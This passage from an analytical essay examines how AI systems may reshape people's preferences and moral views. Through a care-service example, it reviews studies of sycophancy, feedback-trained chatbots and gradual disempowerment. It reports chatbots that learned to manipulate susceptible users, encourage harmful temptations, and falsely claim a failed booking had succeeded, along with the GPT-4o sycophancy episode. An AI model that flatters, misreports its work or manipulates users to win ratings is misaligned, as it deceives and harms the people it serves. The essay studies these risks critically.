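The last rule is the most cautious about harming any of a person's possible selves, because it gives each one a veto. If several policies remain after the vetoes, the system must choose one that it could not improve for one self without making it worse for another. The rule still permits some influence. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Either career would lead Taylor to prefer it over the other, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying undecided is worst, so an assistant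 may encourage either one.

A person's possible selves rarely all agree. Diana is slumped on her sofa, scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. When she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she has exercised she is glad of them and wants more. The cautious rule gives the tired Diana a veto, so the trainer never nudges her. In the same way, a child who would rather not learn to read could veto a teacher, and an addict who would rather not recover could veto a therapist.

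Diana's scores are identical to Bob's, though her case involves nudges and his involves conspiracy content. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and would at least hesitate about Diana, but a rule that uses only the scores must treat them the same way. The designer has to judge which changes are good for people or which influences are legitimate, and she can't settle that by collecting more ratings.

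The cautious rule also depends on what counts as inaction. Suppose that in both of the care service's surveys, clients would have rated an empty flat 2 out of 10, lower than they rated machine companions either time. If inaction means an empty flat, both the earlier and the later client prefer the companion, so the rule allows it. If inaction means that the visits continue, the earlier client rates the companion 3 points below a visitor, so the rule rejects it. Managers who had already cancelled the visits could truthfully say that without the companions their clients would have nobody. Recommender systems raise the same difficulty. The 2022 simulation used random recommendations to represent having no recommender, but people without a recommender don't read articles at random.

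The veto belongs only to selves that the person could become, given what the system can do. The treatment of Huxley's menial workers would pass this test easily, because no one can turn them into people who would object. The treatment of a client who joined the care service long after her last visitor had gone might also pass, if her companion could do nothing to show her what she was missing. The paper acknowledges that people may aspire to states of mind they cannot reach, and that including these states would require further normative judgements.

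### Incentives, abilities and welcome influence

A system can have an influence incentive and never act on it. Bob's system scores highest by converting him only because it can, and a real recommender might have no content that would convert him. Even if it did, training might not find the strategy. The theorem describes the best possible policies, but training usually finds policies that are good rather than optimal. A companion's training might go years without picking up the connection between the niece's visits and the companion's ratings. The model's definition of an incentive is also broad. It covers any case in which every best policy changes how a person's wants develop, compared with inaction, even if the change is only a side effect.

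These points limit what we can predict about a particular system, but they are not very reassuring about the long run. A system that gets better at predicting and persuading people will find more of the strategies that its scoring rewards. Carroll and colleagues find these incentives even when the designer cares only about the user's welfare, and commercial pressure may add to them.

Much influence is also welcome, and a system that avoided all of it would be no use as a tutor. A teacher may get a bored pupil to love chemistry, and a therapist may help a patient stop thinking he is worthless. Both have changed the person who will later judge their work, so by the model's definition both have influenced someone's reward function. If Bob had been converted by accurate reporting of a real scandal, his scores could have been the same, but we would say that he had learned something.

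The scores don't record how Bob came to change his mind, which matters to Elster and Colburn. Following Colburn, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, treat changing someone's preferences through learning and character planning as permissible, but not through manipulation or induced addiction. They also note that people have preferences about how their preferences form. A client might be delighted that her companion taught her to like opera by playing some every evening, and furious to learn that it had talked her out of seeing her niece, even if both had made her equally content. The 2024 model can't directly represent such preferences, because its reward functions score the system's actions in each situation but not the change from one state of mind to another.

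## What has been measured in people who use AI systems

Simulations of recommender systems can't show how often AI systems influence real people. Since 2024, researchers have also trained chatbots on thumbs-up ratings, tested flattering advice on thousands of volunteers and analysed more than a million real conversations. Researchers have learned a good deal about how people rate AI systems that may be influencing them, but much less about whether those systems change what people think is right.

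### Chatbots that learned whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small chatbot that already had safety training. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot to give more of the answers that the simulated users rated highly, then repeated the process with new conversations.

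Within a few rounds, the chatbot was behaving badly. In one setting, users told it about a temptation, such as drugs or theft, and it learned to encourage them to give in because they rewarded encouragement. In another, it learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme.

In a third setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give a thumbs down if the chatbot admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea anyway, for example because of the weather in New York. A user who accepted that suggestion would decide against a trip they couldn't book, much as Aesop's fox decided against the grapes he couldn't reach, but for a reason the chatbot supplied.

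Most people presumably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers also mixed susceptible users with sensible ones. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise and manipulate them while giving everyone else proper advice. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of finding no susceptible users. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for sycophancy (an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy). Adding safety examples to the training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

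The susceptible users were unusually easy to identify because the researchers had an AI system write background details implying that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real people seldom come with such a description. The experiment therefore shows that training on ratings can produce selective manipulation, but not how many real users would reward manipulation.

### The GPT-4o update

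In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published the following month, reports that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

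Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good test and trial results. It relied on the results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

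Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell from its account how much the ratings contributed. Users noticed and complained, which is somewhat reassuring, but they had been using the previous version a few days earlier, and the flattery was crude. If the model had become slightly more flattering each month, they would have had no such comparison.

### What flattering advice does to a quarrel

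Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a kind of flattery that is harder to notice, in which an AI system tells someone that she behaved well in a dispute. They first measured how common it is by giving 11 leading models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, yet the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. These percentages leave out replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved.

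The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. Roughly half got a model that took their side about as often as commercial systems do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they looked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, so that opinions could change and nobody would get too upset.

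The table shows how answers on scales from 1 to 7 differed between people who got the sycophantic replies and people who got the critical ones.

| Question | Imagined conflict (first experiment) | Imagined conflict (second experiment) | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far were you in the right? | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| How willing are you to repair things? | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Repairing things meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew more about these and had already formed a view. In their messages to the other person, 75 per cent of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattery.

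Participants also preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they were 13 per cent more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. They trusted the sycophantic model more, and often called it "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI system lowered their opinion of it, but the reply influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much.

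Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than from flattery making them less so. The experiments also measured what people intended just after one conversation, so some participants may have apologised the next day anyway. Others may have been right not to apologise, since the critical model criticised people whether or not they had done anything wrong.

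The results nevertheless show that ratings can miss a moral complaint for reasons unrelated to adaptation. Suppose a man breaks a promise to his sister and an AI system assures him that he did the right thing. He gives the answer a thumbs up and doesn't apologise. His sister has a moral complaint and may voice it loudly, but the developers will never hear it because only her brother was asked to rate the answer.

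### A week of conversations with Claude

The largest study of ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

They looked for three kinds of distortion, which they illustrate with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. In reality distortion, the AI assistant leads her to believe something false, for instance that the forest is only scrubland. In value judgement distortion, she knows the facts, but the assistant moves her towards a view of what matters that isn't authentically hers, for instance that economic needs should come before the environment. In action distortion, her beliefs and values are intact, but she is short of time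 and sends the council a comment the assistant wrote that doesn't express them.

The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone's values were, so they mostly measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these distortions. One Claude model screened out conversations where this was very unlikely, such as most coding requests, which left 110,233. A more capable model then rated each of these from "none" to "severe". For value judgements, a conversation counted as moderate if the user regularly relied on the assistant to say what was right or wrong, and severe if she systematically handed over her moral judgement, for example by saying she trusted only its ethical guidance.

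Anthropic gives approximate rates in its own summary of the research.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The risk depends heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

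Claude seldom pushed its opinions on people who hadn't asked for them. In the conversations with potential for value judgement distortion, users nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong?", and rarely disputed the answer. Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and told users what to do. In the conversations with potential for reality distortion, it most often confirmed what users already believed, and the most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling.

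The researchers don't think that asking for guidance is bad in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors. They judge it by whether a person's resulting judgements are authentic to her values, meaning her deeper guiding principles rather than her passing preferences. This standard leaves open how she came to have those principles. Suppose one of the care service's clients has come to believe, from ten years without visitors, that old people should not expect company. An assistant that talked her out of this belief might count as distorting her values, while one that agreed with her might not.

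### How far to trust the classifier

To check the ratings, a human labeller rated 50 conversations on seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. Ratings from the model used for the main analysis matched 74 per cent of these exactly and were within one level of 96 per cent. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because each scale has only four levels, so a rater who called every conversation "mild" would be within one level unless the right answer was "severe".

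We also can't learn much about very rare cases from a check on 50 conversations. If the classifier wrongly found severe potential for reality distortion in only 1 conversation in 2,600, half of the cases behind the figure of 1 in 1,300 would be false alarms. The first screening made errors in the other direction, removing about 12 per cent of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

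They also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for her. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent. One group of about 50 users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other false stories, and some of them had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most still believed the stories. Another group of about 50 had sent Claude's words to a partner or relative, and many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These accounts are AI-written summaries of small groups, and nobody interviewed the users.

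In the December conversations, the classifier found no actual value judgement distortion. This is very weak evidence that there was none, because the researchers had found no confirmed example on which to test that part of the classifier. The classifier also relied on users recognising the problem and saying so before the conversation ended. Someone who had adopted Claude's moral verdict as her own would have had no regret to express, so the classifier was least likely to detect the most complete changes.

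### What users gave a thumbs up

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifier to a separate sample of 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8 per cent had a thumbs up. They compared this rate with the rates for conversations the classifier flagged.

| What the classifier found | Share with a thumbs up |
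|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Above the overall rate |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above the overall rate |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgement that wasn't authentically hers | Below the overall rate |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | Below the overall rate |

The table mainly compares people who had realised that something was wrong with people who hadn't, because the classifier used different signs to identify each problem. It often identified a distorted action or value judgement by the user's regret, and people who regret following advice tend to rate it badly. It could identify a false belief from a grateful remark such as "you've opened my eyes". The ratings are therefore weak evidence that people mind when an AI system leads them to betray their values but not when it misleads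 them about the facts.

The low ratings for value judgements are especially uncertain because they depend on the part of the classifier that the researchers could not test on a confirmed example. Regret does not complicate the higher ratings for conversations with only the potential for distortion, and the pattern was similar across topics. But people who rate conversations may differ from other users, and someone who confides in Claude about her marriage may already like it more than someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. We also do not know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

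The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers could not say why. Newer models may have behaved differently, users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been declining across generations of its models, so sycophancy alone seems unlikely to explain the rise.

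If developers trained a model directly on these thumbs-up ratings, they would probably reward some of the conversations that the researchers worry about. Developers often train instead on a preference model, a reward function fitted to people's choices between answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. With an AI system's help, they wrote 360 conversations in which the user practically invited a bad answer. They then had Claude produce 32 answers to each and used the preference model to pick the best. Although users seemed to prefer disempowering answers, selecting with the preference model neither increased nor reduced the share of such answers by much.

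Some of the answers that counted as disempowering seem harmless. In one example, an overwhelmed user who has not eaten by one in the afternoon asks the assistant to "just decide for me". An answer that told her to stop working and eat something counted as disempowering, but one that gave the same advice and asked what sounded doable to her did not. Many people in her position would prefer the first answer and would not be harmed by it, so users who like being told what to do are not always making a mistake.

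### Moral and political opinions

None of these studies measured whether users changed their minds about a moral or political question, but other studies have tested this directly. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues gave people advice from ChatGPT on a version of the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice influenced people's judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot, but 80 per cent said they would have reached the same judgement without it. In the same year Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

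More recently, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two larger experiments of this kind, with 2,582 people writing about issues such as the death penalty. People's opinions again moved towards the side the suggestions favoured, and most people noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

This influence usually goes unnoticed, but it may not be covert in Colburn's sense, because it doesn't seem to depend on people being unaware of it. However, a writer who learned from the general warnings that the assistant might be biased still didn't learn that her own view of the death penalty had moved, or by how much. Colburn's test would require telling her that too.

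AI models can also change people's political views through open persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with AI models instructed to persuade them. The methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. When the researchers questioned some participants again a month later, more than a third of the effect on their views remained.

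Some participants may have changed their opinions because they heard a good argument for the first time, so a change is not necessarily a distortion. But these experiments make it plausible that an AI system could spread a normative conclusion, such as that frail old people have no claim on human company, among people who would later say they had reached it themselves. Nobody has shown that this happens in ordinary use, where people choose their own topics and also hear from friends, newspapers and other AI systems.

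### Before and after

The most important missing evidence is about the effects of long-term use. The experiments on advice and writing mostly measured opinions within minutes, and even a follow-up after a month measured the effect of a single conversation. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether someone who asked Claude for moral verdicts in January was still making her own in December. They mention two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found lasting benefits to psychological health or wellbeing. But a person's values can change while her wellbeing stays the same. No published study seems to have measured people's values before they began using an AI assistant and again after a year or more of use.

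Such a study would be hard to do well, because people's moral answers change even without AI. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the questions over three to five sessions within about two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the repeated questions between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some seemed to consider fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, while others varied with no obvious pattern.

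Suppose 1,000 people use an AI assistant for a year, and 150 of them change their answer about whether a care service owes its clients human company. If 130 of 1,000 similar people who don't use one also change theirs, the assistant might explain very few of the changes. Researchers would need that second group, and they could not simply recruit people who avoid AI, because those people may have had different values to begin with. Researchers would also have to keep people in the study. Of the 1,410 participants in Keswani and colleagues' research, only 132 passed the attention checks and completed all five sessions, which took about two weeks.

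## How a mistaken moral conclusion could leave everyone satisfied

A mistaken moral conclusion could pass from an AI system into an organisation's rules, and from there into what people want. Researchers have observed several of the steps in this process, but separately and in different places. We can combine them in the example of the care service, still assuming that it owes its clients human company and that the AI system was wrong to advise otherwise.

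### One mistake over ten years

The managers first adopt the conclusion, which saves them money and comes from a system they trust. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users rarely disputed its moral judgments, but a management board might be more careful because it has lawyers and must answer to families.

The managers then end the visits and stop recruiting visitors. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in which organisations invest less in people's skills once they expect machines to take over the work. The managers' cuts make a mistake harder to reverse, because after five years a manager with doubts would have to rebuild a whole department before she could send anyone a visitor.

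Complaints probably rise at first. The managers expect that with any change, and when complaints fall they conclude that clients have settled in. By then, many clients have stopped expecting anyone to come, and their neighbours are no better off. But complaints could have followed the same pattern if the rule had been right and clients had merely disliked the disruption.

Some of the words for what clients have lost may also fall out of use. "Lonely" is too common a word to disappear, but people could forget the idea that a care service owes its clients visits. The review form has no box for visits, new staff never hear that clients are owed them, and the companions use "company" to mean a chat. Carmita Wood's case was different, though, because she lacked a concept that nobody had yet introduced. It may be much harder for people to lose a concept they already have.

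Meanwhile, the clients change. If a fifth die or leave each year, only about 11 per cent of the original clients remain after ten years (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Newcomers know what human company is, but they have never had it as part of their care.

Ratings therefore stay high, and the managers take them as proof that the advice was good. The companions' makers use the ratings to train the next model. The service also publishes reports about its satisfied clients, which end up in the training data for the next advisory system. When another care service asks that system what a service owes its clients, the system gives the same conclusion, which ten years of apparent success now seem to support.

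The table shows how strong the evidence is for each step. "Observed" means researchers have seen something similar happen, though not in a care service. "Plausible" means related evidence makes the step likely enough to take seriously, and "speculative" means we have little more than an argument for it.

| Step | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Managers adopt the conclusion | Plausible | Individuals take moral verdicts from chatbots, but organisations may be more careful |
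| They end the visits | Plausible | Machines are cheaper, and the conclusion removes the main objection |
| Expectations and comparisons shift | Observed | Patients with permanent colostomies grew more satisfied, and underpaid women in Newton were content with their own pay |
| Words for the loss fall out of use | Speculative | A missing concept can prevent a complaint, but people may not easily lose one they have |
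| Newcomers never know the alternative | Plausible | Malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh apparently felt no anger until a programme showed them that life could be different |
| Ratings stay high | Plausible | People who have adapted give sincere high ratings, and training on ratings rewards companions that encourage adaptation |
| Managers read the ratings as confirmation | Observed | OpenAI trusted good trial results over its testers' doubts about GPT-4o |
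| Developers train the next system on the ratings | Observed | OpenAI added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training |
| The next system repeats the moral mistake | Speculative | The evidence comes mostly from models and simulations |

The whole story is less likely than any one of its nine steps. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of following from those before it, all nine would happen only about 13 per cent of the time. But only four are needed for the wrong to go unnoticed. The managers must accept the conclusion and end the visits, and the clients must adapt and keep giving high ratings. On the same assumption, those four steps would happen about 41 per cent of the time.

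### What the managers can infer from silence

Suppose one manager initially gave the new rule a 0.3 probability of being wrong. Ten years later there are few complaints. She thinks this had a 0.9 chance of happening if the rule is right, since even a good service sometimes has a bad year. How far her doubts should fall depends on how likely it was to happen if the rule is wrong.

She might think that clients would nearly always object to a real wrong, so that a wrong rule would draw few complaints only 10 per cent of the time. The probability that the rule is right and complaints are few is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the probability that it is wrong and complaints are few is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Since complaints are in fact few, the probability that the rule is wrong is 0.03 / (0.63 + 0.03), or about 0.05, which leaves her little reason to worry.

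But if clients adapt, a wrong rule might draw no complaints 85 per cent of the time. The second figure is then 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255, and the probability of error is 0.255 / (0.63 + 0.255), or about 0.29. This is barely below the 0.3 she started with, so ten years without complaints have rightly done little to change her mind.

She may not know which of these descriptions fits her clients. If she thinks they are equally likely, there is a 47.5 per cent chance that a wrong rule will draw no complaints, the average of 10 and 85 per cent.

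| Chance that a wrong rule stays quiet | Right and few complaints | Wrong and few complaints | Probability of error, given few complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 47.5% (both equally likely) | 0.63 | 0.1425 | 0.18 |
| 85% | 0.63 | 0.255 | 0.29 |

The middle answer is slightly more than halfway between the other two because a low number of complaints is also evidence about the clients. It is more likely if they adapt, so she should raise her probability that they do from 50 to about 57 per cent.

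All these figures are invented, and the manager can't use the complaints record to find the one she most needs, the chance that a wrong rule draws few complaints. But she can reasonably expect that chance to rise over time. In the first year, before clients have adapted, it might be 40 per cent, and few complaints would then lower the probability of error to 0.12 / 0.75, or 0.16. A quiet first year is therefore better evidence for the rule than a quiet tenth year. She also shouldn't count ten quiet years as ten separate pieces of evidence, since clients who have adapted will be quiet every year for the same reason.

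### Acceptance that power has produced

The managers might say that clients have accepted the new rule, and that acceptance helps to justify an arrangement. Bernard Williams (2005) examines this kind of claim about governments in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*. He holds that a state must offer a justification of its power to everyone it claims authority over. Someone may be owed this justification even if she never asks for it, because those who hold power can use it to train people to accept it.

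He therefore proposes what he calls the critical theory principle: if people accept a justification of coercive power only because that same power made them accept it, their acceptance doesn't count. He thinks the principle is sound, but admits it is hard to decide when power has "produced" acceptance in the relevant sense.

Williams had discussed the idea at greater length in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, interprets it as a rule against circular reasoning. Suppose people believe their society is just because their instructors taught them so, and trust the instructors because that society gave them authority. Williams imagines these people asking whether they can assess the instructors independently. If they find that someone's power is the sole reason they accept a moral claim, they no longer have a reason to accept it. They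 can still accept a claim they learned from an authority if it has other support. A child may learn at a compulsory school that the earth goes round the sun, but she can go on believing it because astronomers have evidence that doesn't depend on the school's authority.

In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Newey describes Williams's related question of whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. We can ask something similar about the care service's clients, although the service doesn't threaten anyone and we have to stretch "coercive power" to include its control over who visits them. The first client had already asked her visitors to stop coming, so the service's power didn't produce her acceptance of the rule, and her acceptance counts. If the second client accepts the rule only because she lost interest after her visits ended, her acceptance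 can't help to justify it.

The principle also bears on the managers' trust in the AI system, even though the system has no power over them. They had good reason to trust it about medicines, because a nurse could look up the dose, but no one ever checked its advice about what the service owes people in this way. If the managers now defend that advice by pointing to satisfied clients, they rely on satisfaction that following the advice may have produced. If they ask the system to review its own advice, they are using a source to establish its own reliability, which Aytac says is the kind of error Williams wants to exclude.

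Aytac thinks the principle goes too far as a test of whether a state dominates its subjects. Some citizens may accept a government because the way it treats other people gives them a sense of shared identity with it. Their reasoning would be circular, but nobody would be dominating them. The care service has similar supporters, such as taxpayers who have got used to the lower cost and think well of the managers for it. The service has no power over these taxpayers, so Aytac would not call them dominated. But their approval is poor evidence that the rule is right, because the rule's own effects produced it.

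The rule may still be correct, since a correct rule can also produce its own acceptance. The managers would then have to defend it on grounds other than that acceptance.

### When people stop being necessary

Besides keeping clients company, the visitors saw how the clients were living. Any visitor could have refused to cut a visit short, or told a manager that an old man cried when she left. Machine companions might record the crying, but somebody would have to decide that it mattered.

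Kulveit and colleagues make a general argument of this kind. They think two kinds of influence keep the economy, culture and the state fairly responsive to what people want. People act deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and these systems have always needed people's work. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers can't neglect them entirely, and an official can refuse an order. If AI systems do more of the work, both kinds of influence weaken, even if every AI system does what its users ask. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment and think it could become permanent.

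Some writers expect people to have reasons to welcome the spread of AI. AI companions can provide patience and affection that busy people often can't, and the economy might grow quickly while people lose influence over it. These writers compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the states around them.

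*Gradual Disempowerment* presents an argument but does not measure how far the process has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this type assume uninterrupted technological progress. The care example assumes less, since it would need only a friendly machine and a smaller budget.

Kulveit and colleagues' definition of alignment raises a more serious difficulty for our purposes. They call a social system aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they leave open whether it is just. By that definition, a care service whose clients had fully adapted would be almost perfectly aligned. They acknowledge that culture shapes what people want, and reply that we can still ask how a culture affects people's welfare. That reply requires a standard of welfare that doesn't depend on the wants the culture has shaped, which critics of adaptive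 preferences have been looking for.

Sharma and colleagues suggest an earlier stage, in which people compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. Such a team may win because its work is faster or cheaper, even if the work doesn't express its human members' values. A manager who let an assistant draft her policy on visits might produce a better-written document than a rival who spent a month arguing about hers with staff, and the board might prefer the better-written one.

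### How advice can come back as evidence

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study what happens when AI systems learn from people who have learned from AI systems. In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Each person takes their own noisy measurements. The AI system combines everyone's beliefs and tells them the result, which they treat as independent information. Because the result already includes their earlier views, they count the same evidence twice. They become more confident, the AI system learns from their updated beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

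The outcome depends on the number of people, *n*, and on two levels of trust. The AI system gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI system's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means taking it at face value. If *n*λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, the group is certain to approach the truth eventually. If it is greater than 1, the group is certain not to, and in simulations the group became confident of a false answer. With 100 people, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 if both weights are 0.2, and 0.25 if both are 0.05.

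The product is the factor by which a piece of evidence grows or shrinks each time it goes from the people to the AI system and back. If the factor is 0.9, the evidence has about 12 per cent of its original weight after 20 round trips. If the factor is 1.1, the evidence has nearly seven times its original weight, so errors in the earliest measurements outweigh anything people measure later. Qiu and colleagues note that large groups don't automatically cross the threshold, because people tend to give each opinion less weight when there are more opinions.

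We can't use the model to learn whether moral views behave this way, because it assumes that a true answer exists and that everyone keeps taking unbiased measurements of it. The closest thing a client has to a measurement might be her own sense that something is missing, and adaptation can bias that sense too.

In a second test, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model to simulate 100 people with opinions on topics such as whether a falling population is good for the young. The simulated people repeatedly consulted a supposed expert that only summarised their own opinions. On all four topics, the group moved close to one extreme. But every participant was a copy of the same model and was told how far to trust the expert, so real people with other sources of information might behave quite differently.

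Qiu and colleagues also examined about 838,000 real ChatGPT conversations from 167,000 users over a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on those related to morality, politics or religion. Over time, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downward each time a newer version replaced an older one. The most active 1 per cent of users showed a loss of variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers call this early evidence and aren't sure why the drops occurred. People who write about fewer subjects may still disagree about them, so we can't conclude that their opinions converged, let alone on something false.

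*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a different model, which explains why users might not notice such a problem. Each simulated person has an assistant that learns her values and influences them in turn. As social conditions gradually change, so do the values that would serve her best. She uses the assistant as long as its picture of her values fits her, but she never checks whether those values still suit her circumstances. Her values and the assistant's picture of them can therefore both become wrong for her circumstances while she remains happy to use it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

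The table applies their formulas with the settings they normally use and a steady drift in social conditions of 0.002 per step.

| Strength of the assistant's influence | Distance between her values and those that would serve her best | Distance between her values and the assistant's picture of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Normal setting | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Five times normal | 0.24 | 0.02 |

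As the assistant's influence grows, she falls further behind, but the only distance that affects her use of the assistant stays the same. In the model, flattery makes the trap worse by hiding even that distance.

We should be careful about applying the model's recommendations to the care service. The simulated assistant does harm by holding people to their old values, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that assistants should adapt to their users faster. But the second client might benefit from an assistant that remembered how much she used to enjoy visitors. An assistant that quickly adapted to her new indifference couldn't remind her of that enjoyment. The model also doesn't assume that the values best suited to current conditions are morally right, and Tomašev and colleagues say that resisting a social process can sometimes be a moral necessity.

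### Where the mistake could come to light

Some losses go on hurting, as poverty did in the German studies. If enough clients keep missing human company, satisfaction will fall and stay low. The managers will then know that something is wrong, but if they still think they owe clients only comfort and entertainment, they will look for the fault there. They may order livelier companions or ask doctors about antidepressants. They will recognize the wrong only if someone connects the clients' pain with the visits.

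People who remember the visits could make that connection, including the longest-standing clients, the clients' children and the visitors who lost their jobs. Their memories are most useful early on, when many of them can confirm one another's accounts. After ten years, a daughter who says that her mother was happier with visitors has one story against thousands of ratings, and a manager can easily dismiss it as nostalgia.

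Outsiders might notice too. If a neighbouring service still sent visitors, clients and inspectors could compare the two. Kulveit and colleagues observe that competition used to limit how much harm a culture could do, since communities with very destructive practices tended to lose out to others. That protection works only if the harm makes an organisation less competitive. A service that saves money by wronging its clients may take contracts away from the neighbour that still sends visitors, which would remove the basis for comparison.

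A rival adviser is perhaps the best hope, because the managers could consult one before changing anything. If they had asked three AI systems and one had argued that old people do have a claim on company, they would at least have known that the question was open. But systems from different companies can share mistakes. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney, and users and journalists wrote about it widely. Kulveit and colleagues report that later models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1, could easily slip into the same behaviour, and suggest that these models had been trained on those accounts. If a moral conclusion spread this way, three advisers might agree because they had all learned from the same reports. Managers who are short of money may also stop asking once they get the answer they want.

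Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking as another force against false agreement. A fact-checker could correct an AI system that claimed visitors spread infection, but not one that claimed frail old people are owed no company. People would have to argue about the second claim, which they are less likely to do if everyone seems satisfied.

### Could anything prove the critics wrong?

A defender of the managers might object that no response from clients could count against the critics, who take complaints as evidence that the rule is wrong and silence as evidence that clients have adapted to it. Some writing about false consciousness is open to this objection.

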